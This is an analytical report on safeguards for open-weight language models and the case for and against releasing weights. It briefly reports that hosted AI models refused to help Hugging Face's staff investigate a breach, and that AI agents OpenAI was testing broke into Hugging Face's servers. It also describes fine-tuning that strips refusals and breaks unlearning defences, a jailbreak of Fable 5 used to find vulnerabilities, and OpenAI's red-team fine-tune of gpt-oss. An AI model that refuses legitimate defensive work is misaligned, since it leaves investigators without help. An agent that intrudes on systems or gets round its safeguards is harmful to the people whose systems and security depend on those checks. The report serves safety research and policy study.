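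*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity on dangerous text points in a direction unrelated to the original. Earlier comparisons had found it the most resistant method of its kind. The protection quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the protected models on general text unrelated to dangerous biology. That text contained none of the facts the models had seemed to lack, so they must have had them all along.

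The early TAR model's recovery in a chat format is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a score of just over 45% could come from good guessing. The scores above 60% after fine-tuning are harder to explain by guessing. Qi and colleagues also warn that a model's WMDP score is sometimes unrelated to whether it has lost a given kind of weapons knowledge.

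The evidence does not prove that unlearning must fail. The survey lists several approaches that researchers have not properly tried, including running unlearning methods for much longer, applying them during pretraining, and training against a wider range of attacks. It also suggests that methods applied after pretraining may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge. For now, a low score after unlearning is weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge being tested.

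### Keeping dangerous material out of pretraining

If removing knowledge from a model is so difficult, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in whether the team had first removed documents related to biological threats.

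The filter has two stages. First, a program looks for terms from a list, such as names and techniques that occur often in dangerous biology, and lets through any document with fewer than two. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage, which reduces the computing needed for the second. A small language model then classifies the rest, separating documents that are really about a dangerous subject from those that only contain the terms, such as a textbook chapter on cells. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing that training did.

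For their strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training, and many were harmless. The resulting models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They scored no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, which prevents a model from comparing the answers with one another.

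The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the removed subjects, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also failed to restore the biology knowledge, although it did restore it in models protected by circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

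The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and probably cost about $200, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. It used 305 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 of the number used in the models' pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not very much, and that someone able to run a hundred fine-tuning steps could run thousands more.

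*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the main obstacle for attackers is finding good training data, because they have to teach a filtered model the subject. The WMDP questions and accompanying collections of text cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. Collecting truly dangerous material might require experts that most attackers don't have. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it, and *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that the relation between the effort put into such a dataset and its effect is poorly understood. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the team that built the models, which calls for some caution after what happened to TAR. The filtered models' resistance does at least have a simple explanation, which is that material on the subject was filtered out of their training data.

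The models were weak by current standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters. The team gave the models no chat training and stopped pretraining once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the standard biology test, so filtering had to keep out less knowledge than it would in a leading model.

The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with incorrect information and added these to the last part of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often increased the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the rewritten text familiarised the models with biology vocabulary, which helped them guess.

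### Information supplied at the time of use

A model trained on data with a subject filtered out can still use information about that subject when it is included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage.

This gap is serious because many people now connect models to search tools. Circuit breaking helped, since it interferes with how a model processes the subject as well as with what the model remembers. A filtered model with circuit breaking added resisted using the supplied passages. But all the defences failed when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

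It is less clear how much a model would help a criminal if it could look up dangerous information but had not been trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it would add little, because the person could find anything the model's search tool could. The survey, which shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, notes that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of models. A model with no background in virology might then search badly and misread what it finds, which would make filtering more useful than the open-book test suggests. The survey reports no known direct test of this in large models.

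A filtered model can still use sensitive information it is given, and for a hosted model this weakness can be an advantage. A provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only when a trusted scientist is using it.

### Putting capabilities in removable parts

With filtering, a developer must choose one version of the model for everybody or pay for several training runs. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, propose an alternative called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The method trains a single model with the sensitive subjects in separate parts, which the developer can later leave out.

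Each layer of a transformer contains a block of weights that processes one position in the text at a time. GRAM keeps this block as a core and adds a much smaller block, called a module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is the sum of whichever parts are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

$h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input and $E_i$ is the $i$-th part. The switch $m_i$ is either 1 or 0, and the core's switch, $m_1$, is always 1.

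The separation comes from controlling which text updates which weights. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Training on general text always updates the shared weights, with a random module occasionally switched on so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it. A developer who wants a model without virology deletes that module. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

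Roland and colleagues express their results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means that a model predicts text on that subject as well as a normal model did after 60% of its training. In a small test on children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep. In one example, it scored 0.61 on a removed topic, close to the 0.65 that filtering achieved. The score for a removed topic stays above zero because a model can predict much of a story about deadlines, for example, from its general knowledge of English.

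They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised or proprietary code). GRAM matched five separately filtered models for about a fifth of the training cost. An unlearning method tested alongside it lost most of its effect after fine-tuning, while GRAM withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

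GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the team labelled only half of the training text by subject. Filtering then missed half the sensitive documents, and its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The team thinks once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. If this holds at larger scales, it would matter in practice, because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

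Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects grew with size, and GRAM followed the same trend. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which are present in any text, while larger ones learn more field-specific facts. If so, filtering should become more effective as models grow. The opposite happens with refusals, where the safety gap widens with size.

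That trend is encouraging, but it comes from a mild test. The fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and the paper describes this as a limited adversary. The two largest models had only one training run each. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task, and don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also acknowledge that developers of leading models may not want the added complexity.

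A simpler alternative for open release did nearly as well in most of these tests. A developer can pretrain on filtered data, train a small add-on for each sensitive subject, and publish the model without the add-ons. With either method, the public gets a model without the sensitive parts, and the developer can still offer the full version to approved customers.

### Which dangers does filtering suit?

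Filtering depends on identifying the documents that teach a dangerous ability. Biology is the most promising case because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific facts and procedures found in a small part of the scientific literature. *Deep Ignorance* supports this, as does a 2025 Anthropic study that, according to Roland and colleagues, found filtering highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

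Some evidence counts against filtering even within the sciences. According to the survey, one attempt at filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and another study found that filtering did not give durable protection on narrower scientific topics. The reasons are hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how. Larger models also learn more from each document and can sometimes piece together a fact that no single document states, but it isn't known whether they will need much heavier filtering as a result. The trend that Roland and colleagues found does not settle this because it stops at 5 billion parameters.

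Filtering pretraining data works badly against behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Two groups that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text found that their models, after safety training, sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, from almost any text, because neither requires precise information. A model may even need to have seen some harmful material to recognise and refuse it. If they are right, filtering can do little about fraud, where the dangerous skill is mostly writing a convincing email.

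Computer security falls somewhere in between. Two results favour filtering. TAR lowered Llama's score on security questions from 46.4% to 23.6%, with less loss of general knowledge than for biology, and GRAM also separated cybersecurity papers from the rest of its training data. But these results measure a model's knowledge of security, using exam questions or the prediction of research papers. Much of the danger comes from what a model can do with code, and finding a flaw in a program is the same work whether the person intends to repair it or exploit it.

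A developer could filter guides to specific attacks out of the training data, which might slow a novice down. But the developer could hardly remove general programming skill without ruining the model for paying users. The survey lists the overlap between offensive and defensive security as an unsolved problem, and Roland and colleagues concede that there may be no way to separate abilities that overlap this much. As models get better at coding, filtering will probably do less and less to prevent cyberattacks, regardless of how well it works in biology.

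### What researchers consider unsolved

The survey describes 16 open problems in five areas: choosing training data, tamper-resistant training and unlearning, testing models under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing where copies and modified versions go. According to the survey, a 2025 toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute covers all five areas. The toolkit also includes measures outside the weights, such as publishing documentation, checking customers' identities, and withdrawing and replacing a model that proves hazardous.

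Of the safeguards that act on the weights, choosing the pretraining data has the best evidence so far. But the survey questions whether any method can yet add enough resistance to matter. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear whether the need for good data would stop anyone. Researchers also don't know how the cost changes with model size, because each step costs more on a larger model, but a larger model may need fewer steps to learn the same thing. The forum post reports finding no rigorous study of this and calls it a crucial question for safeguards in general.

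Outsiders also have no good way to check a developer's claims about how it filtered its training data. Cryptographers have designed proofs that would let a developer show, without publishing the data, that a model went through a particular training process without certain material. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights still takes far too much computation to be practical.

Developers publish little about their work on durable safeguards. The survey examined the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only one model, gpt-oss, came with a study of the effects of malicious fine-tuning. Some developers may do more than they report, but their incentives are limited, because research on durable safeguards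 is expensive and even a successful safeguard will fail after enough fine-tuning.

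## What does open release offer that restricted access does not?

No safeguard in the weights yet holds against a determined person, so the case for open release depends on what people gain from it and whether they could gain the same in a way that a developer can reverse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made the first full argument that they often could. It considered how much of each main benefit of open-source software a developer could supply through hosted access, staged release or special arrangements for researchers. It concluded that openness had done more good than harm so far, but that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. The argument is much stronger for some benefits than for others.

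### Scrutiny and research by outsiders

Anyone with an account can test a hosted model by sending it requests, which is enough for many evaluations. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before its release without having the weights. Hosted fine-tuning allows further tests, and in 2023 Qi's team used it to show how easily GPT-3.5 Turbo lost its refusals. A provider can also reward the public for finding faults. An early trial of this for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, although OpenAI learned little from them that its own testers had not already found.

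Research on what happens inside a model requires much deeper access. The researchers who traced refusal to a small part of a model's internal activity had to read and alter that activity, so they used Llama, Gemma and other downloadable models. Anthropic's staff can do the same with Claude, but outsiders have to take their results on trust. Seger and colleagues gave this benefit of open release little weight in 2023 because the techniques did not yet work on the largest models.

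One proposal is a research API, a service that would give approved outsiders deeper access to a closed model. In principle, this could supply nearly everything safety researchers need. But the developer chooses who gets in and may prefer sympathetic researchers. Outsiders may also not know what to ask for, since a developer has little reason to reveal what it suspects about its own model. One team had to omit a comparison of two OpenAI model families from an experiment because it could not find out whether they shared a base model. An independent body could decide who gets access, as Seger and colleagues suggest, but it would need some power to make developers cooperate.

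Outside research on open weights helps attackers as well as defenders. In 2023, researchers used open-weight models to find attacks that also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Providers learned of the weakness and attackers learned a new method from the same work.

### Private and offline use

Someone who runs a model on their own machine does not have to trust a provider with their data. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open release, contrasts this technical assurance with the "parchment guarantees" of a closed service. A provider can promise confidentiality and later change its terms. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend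 access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the change had real drawbacks in its dealings with customers.

Many law firms and hospitals would be satisfied with a contract under which the provider keeps none of their data. The Fable policy suggests that such contracts may be hardest to get for the strongest models, because providers worry most about misuse of those models. A user who runs a model privately, however, has to protect the data and may be worse at it than a large provider.

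Open release lets people use a model offline, which hosted access does not. A clinic with an unreliable connection needs a model on its own computer, and some capable models are now small enough to run there. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. The leading open-weight models are still too large to run on a laptop.

### Adapting a model to a language or a task

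According to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of the French company Mistral's models by August 2025. Such counts usually include near-copies and abandoned experiments, so they are better evidence of how freely people experiment than of how much they benefit.

Small language communities are a common example, because a large provider has little commercial reason to serve them well. Seger and colleagues point to EleutherAI and BigScience, open research groups with members on at least four continents and projects that include language tools for speakers of non-dominant languages. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* mentions a more recent case, in which the actor and director Ben Affleck used open-weight models with his own dataset on a film project.

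Much adaptation does not require the weights, though. Duolingo built language tutoring on ChatGPT, and hosted fine-tuning could probably have served the film project too, if its makers were willing to upload their dataset. But the provider decides which models customers may adapt and for how long, and according to OpenAI's documentation, its fine-tuning service is already being phased out. A company with a large contract may be able to negotiate over this, but a few thousand speakers of a minority language probably can't. Seger and colleagues consider new applications the kind of progress that open release helps most. As substitutes, they suggest add-ons that the developer reviews, or downloads for vetted companies, but under both the developer still decides which uses are worthwhile.

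### Price and competition

Someone who downloads a model pays to run it but avoids the much larger cost of training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2 70B cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Even at 6 cents each, $1.7 million would pay for about 28 million prompts.

The price of using an open-weight model through a host depends on competition between hosts. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how any company with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI, can offer a published model. A host that charges much more than its computing costs will therefore lose customers to another host with the same model. Anthropic controls who may sell Claude, so nobody can undercut Anthropic's price in this way.

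Providers of closed models also compete with one another and offer small models cheaply, so hosted access can be cheap without open weights. Open-weight rivals add to the pressure on prices. Moonshot caused alarm in Silicon Valley in July 2026 because its Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

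These low prices don't include the cost of training, which somebody still has to pay. AI Frontiers concedes that only firms with other lucrative businesses may be willing to give leading models away, and perhaps only for a time. The Manhattan Institute attributes China's position in open-weight models partly to state subsidies. Users who rely on these models pay little, but no contract guarantees them the next version.

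### Less power in a few companies

Supporters of open release often say that it democratises AI. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things this can mean: more people take part in developing AI, more people use it, more people share in the profits, or the public has a say in how companies and governments control it. Open weights help most with development and least with public control. A company that publishes a model decides to do so on its own, just as it would if it kept the model private. To have a say in that decision, the public needs regulation, a citizens' assembly or some other democratic process, none of which depends on the weights being public.

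Even the benefit for development is limited. Seger and colleagues estimated that training a new leading model in 2023 cost between $10 million and $100 million, and expected the cost to rise a hundredfold. Outsiders who modify a published model therefore inherit the decisions of the company that could afford to train it. The company can also gain influence, because outsiders improve its model for free and become recruits who already know its tools.

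Open weights make it very hard for anyone to take a model away from the people who depend on it.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive security work. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

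The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a new filter, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after they had lost it. More than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies had regained Mythos a few days earlier, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The claim that the weakness was minor comes from Anthropic, which also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong.

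A product built on a downloaded model would have kept working throughout. Government pressure affected GPT-5.6 as well as Fable. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports.

The advantage is real but limited. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, or to a competitor's. Accounts with several providers protect a business against most single withdrawals, though not against an order that covers the whole industry. Having a copy of the weights also does not exempt a company from the law, so a bank would have to obey a ban on its model even if its copy still worked. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, US officials have repeatedly considered restrictions on Chinese models, including a rule that would have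 made American companies that host them liable for security breaches.

Users of open models also depend on the developer for each new version. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on advanced AI, with thresholds that include two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft would not restrict access through apps and APIs. If it becomes law in this form, a Chinese developer could continue to serve foreign customers but might need permission to let them download its best models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. If it did, users would keep the copies they have, but those would gradually fall behind newer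 models.

The power that cut off Anthropic's customers in June also lets a provider stop misuse. If the Amazon report had revealed a serious danger, switching the model off would have been the right response, but nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's staff did not yet know who was responsible. They had a log of more than 17,000 actions and wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

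Hugging Face's staff first tried to reconstruct the attack with leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among these models. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. They say the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company. OpenAI has confirmed that the reconstruction was already under way with open models when its team made contact.

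Restricted access could have provided part of this. A provider could have adjusted its filters for the security team, as Anthropic does for some security professionals, but only if the team had applied and been verified before the attack. The team would also have had to send live credentials to another company during the breach. Hugging Face advises others to have a suitable model vetted and ready to run before they need it, and adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

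This is one of the best examples of someone needing a benefit that hosted access did not provide. But it is a single case, and Hugging Face is unusual among victims in having the hardware and expertise to set up a large model at short notice. A small hospital in the same position would probably need a security firm to do it.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The success of Kimi K3 led to reports that parts of the US government wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had 25 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not.

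The letter's signatories make the familiar case for wider access, competition and customer control, and also argue that openness improves security. They say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. Closed models can be broken into or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release, but they do not think prohibition is the right response.

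Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or hostile states, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases, and wanted to find out through mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

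Research on safeguards gives some support to each side. Qi and colleagues showed that two tamper-resistant models failed, and they could do so only because the developers had published the models. This is the kind of outside testing that the letter refers to. But finding a weakness does not fix the copies that people already have.

Both sides have money at stake. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. These interests are a reason to check each side's arguments carefully, but they don't show which side is right.

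Amodei's position is strongest on irreversibility, since a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. The best counterargument is that withholding a model protects people only if attackers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. If they can, caution mostly deprives defenders, as it did at Hugging Face. Tests before release cannot resolve the whole disagreement, because they measure what a model can do, and whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how many people on each side will use it and how quickly they can act.

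### Attack and defence in different fields

The argument between the letter and Amodei is hard to settle in general because the answer depends on the kind of attack. Seger and colleagues draw on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who listed the factors that decide whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. For both sides, the factors are whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, they also include how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

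Ordinary software does well by these standards. Attackers would probably find many flaws without help, a patch usually fixes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it quickly. Biology may do badly, since Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, meaning the whole operation, not just vaccine design.

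A simple model shows how much timing matters. Let $a$ be the time attackers need to prepare an attack with a new AI model, $f$ the time defenders need to find a remedy, $s$ the time it takes to spread the remedy, and $h$ any head start that defenders have with the model. The period in which people are exposed is:

$$W = \max(0,\; f + s - a - h)$$

Suppose a software attack takes 10 days to prepare, and a patch takes 2 days to write and 20 days to reach most users. (The numbers in this paragraph are invented for illustration.) If everyone gets the model at once, the defenders' head start $h$ is zero and people are exposed for 12 days. A two-week head start removes the exposure. Now suppose an attack with a new virus takes 200 days to prepare, and a vaccine takes 300 days to develop and another 600 days to make and deliver. With no head start, people are exposed for 700 days, and a two-week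 head start reduces that only to 686 days.

Staged release can give defenders a head start, as with Anthropic's early access for selected security partners. Open release on the first day cannot, because attackers and defenders can download the model at the same time. So for software, a short delay before open release could keep much of the benefit for defenders and remove much of the risk. In biology, the delay would have to be very long, and defenders might not know which virus to prepare for.

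The formula assumes that the attack succeeds, so it does not cover whether current models make success much more likely, which experiments have begun to measure. The formula also uses a single figure for how long a patch takes to spread, although many people run out-of-date software without knowing it. An attacker needs only one important system that nobody has updated, so broad access to a strong model could still seriously harm computer security.

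| Field | Main defences | What slows them down | Which side broad access probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | Finding and patching them before attackers do | Systems that nobody updates | Often defenders, if they act quickly |
| Pandemic viruses | Vaccines, treatments, checks on orders for genetic material | Development, manufacture and delivery | Attackers, if the model gives substantial help |
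| Fraud | Banks that block payments, platforms that remove fake accounts | Each deception is aimed at a person, whom no update can fix | Unclear |
| Flaws in an open-weight model | A better version | Users who keep the old copy | Attackers |

Several of these defences do not require an open-weight model. A bank can stop a suspicious payment however the criminal wrote the email, and a company that makes genetic material can refuse a dangerous order. AI Frontiers uses this to argue against relying so heavily on restrictions on the model itself. The point is fair, and it also weakens the letter's claim that defenders need such models, because many of the people protecting the public would do much the same work without open weights.

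The fields also differ in who the defenders are. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, and no provider could vet every organisation before an emergency. Far fewer people develop vaccines, and many of them work in institutions that a provider can identify, so restricted access could serve them fairly well. Seger and colleagues similarly argue that a small group could use a dangerous drug discovery system under supervision and everyone could still have the medicines. Restricted access would, however, exclude some qualified people because of where they are, such as the life scientists who reached Claude through a covert platform in 2026.

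## How much misuse does releasing the weights add?

Some people who misuse an open-weight model could have done the same harm without it. A fraudster who writes emails with a downloaded model might otherwise have used a hosted one or copied an old letter. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. This can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus, as of January 2025, that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk.

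### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating how much misuse releasing the weights adds. Its 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. The table applies the steps to faked sexual images of real people made without their consent, a threat the paper itself analyses.

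| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Faked sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models | People have long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images with older techniques |
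| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add to steps 2 and 3 | Someone can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without any skill |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond to the addition | Sites can remove models made for this purpose, but general image models run on phones and laptops and are beyond recall |
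| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer depends on | Older models will stay in use however safe new ones are, and small or encrypted platforms may not cooperate |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here and that good defences will be hard to find. They saw much less added risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had programs for that, defenders could run the same programs, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Nobody can withdraw released weights in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine how much risk they add.

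They also checked seven published analyses of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. An incomplete analysis may still be right about the danger, but it can't establish that open release made the danger worse. The six steps also aren't enough to decide whether to release a model, because they don't weigh the risk against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

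The answers also go out of date. The 2024 conclusion about software flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research organisation's collected findings, lists an October 2026 study that puts this in doubt. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This was a researchers' test, not an attack on real users, but it is much stronger evidence of ability than anything Kapoor and colleagues had. It still doesn't measure marginal risk, because a hosted model might have done the same work if its safeguards allowed it.

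### Why the baseline decides the answer

Suppose a novice has the following chances of completing some harmful project. (The numbers are invented.)

| Help available | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Search engine only | 2% |
| Hosted models with their safeguards | 4% |
| Best existing open model, with its refusals removed | 5% |
| New open model, with its refusals removed | 6% |

The new model raises the risk by 4 percentage points compared with a search engine, 2 compared with hosted models and 1 compared with the best existing open model. A critic could therefore correctly say that it triples the risk compared with a search engine, and a supporter that it raises the risk by a fifth compared with the best existing open model.

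For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the natural baseline is the best existing open model, because attackers would still have it if the developer withheld the new one. For a government deciding whether to allow open releases at all, the baseline is hosted models alone, because attackers would have had nothing else if nobody had published any weights. Against that second baseline, open release as a practice has added 2 points, even though the latest model added only 1 over the best earlier open model.

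Publishing an equally capable model adds little misuse if almost anyone can get past the safeguards on hosted models, but a great deal if those safeguards stop most attackers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe, and they may well be right about fraud or hacking. Anthropic's newer weapons filters held up much better in testing, which is a reason to hesitate before treating hosted models as freely available for biological misuse.

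### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure how much the release would add to the risk of misuse. Its researchers played the part of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a model of its quality from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

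The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with dangerous requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer security. The biology training used specialist material and improved the model's use of a web browser. The security training used hacking contests, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden code.

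Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused requests, which can be misleading. On a test of long written answers about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused the questions. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with a no-refusals version of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, to represent what an attacker might get from o3 by defeating its safeguards or splitting a project into harmless parts. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

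| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Diagnosing failed experiments, using unpublished procedures | Worse | Better, by a statistically significant margin |

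OpenAI ran four more biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

Fine-tuning made little difference in computer security. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and web browsing rarely helped. Scores on professional-level contests rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss was level with o3 or below it. All the models failed completely on simulated networks unless they received hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be feasible for someone privately searching published code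 for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights might add a small amount of biological capability but would not go significantly beyond what was already available. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release them.

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Other flaws had the opposite effect. The version of o3 without refusals shows what an attacker could get by defeating every safeguard, and most attackers would get less than that from a hosted model. The training data were also fairly small, so a specialist might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

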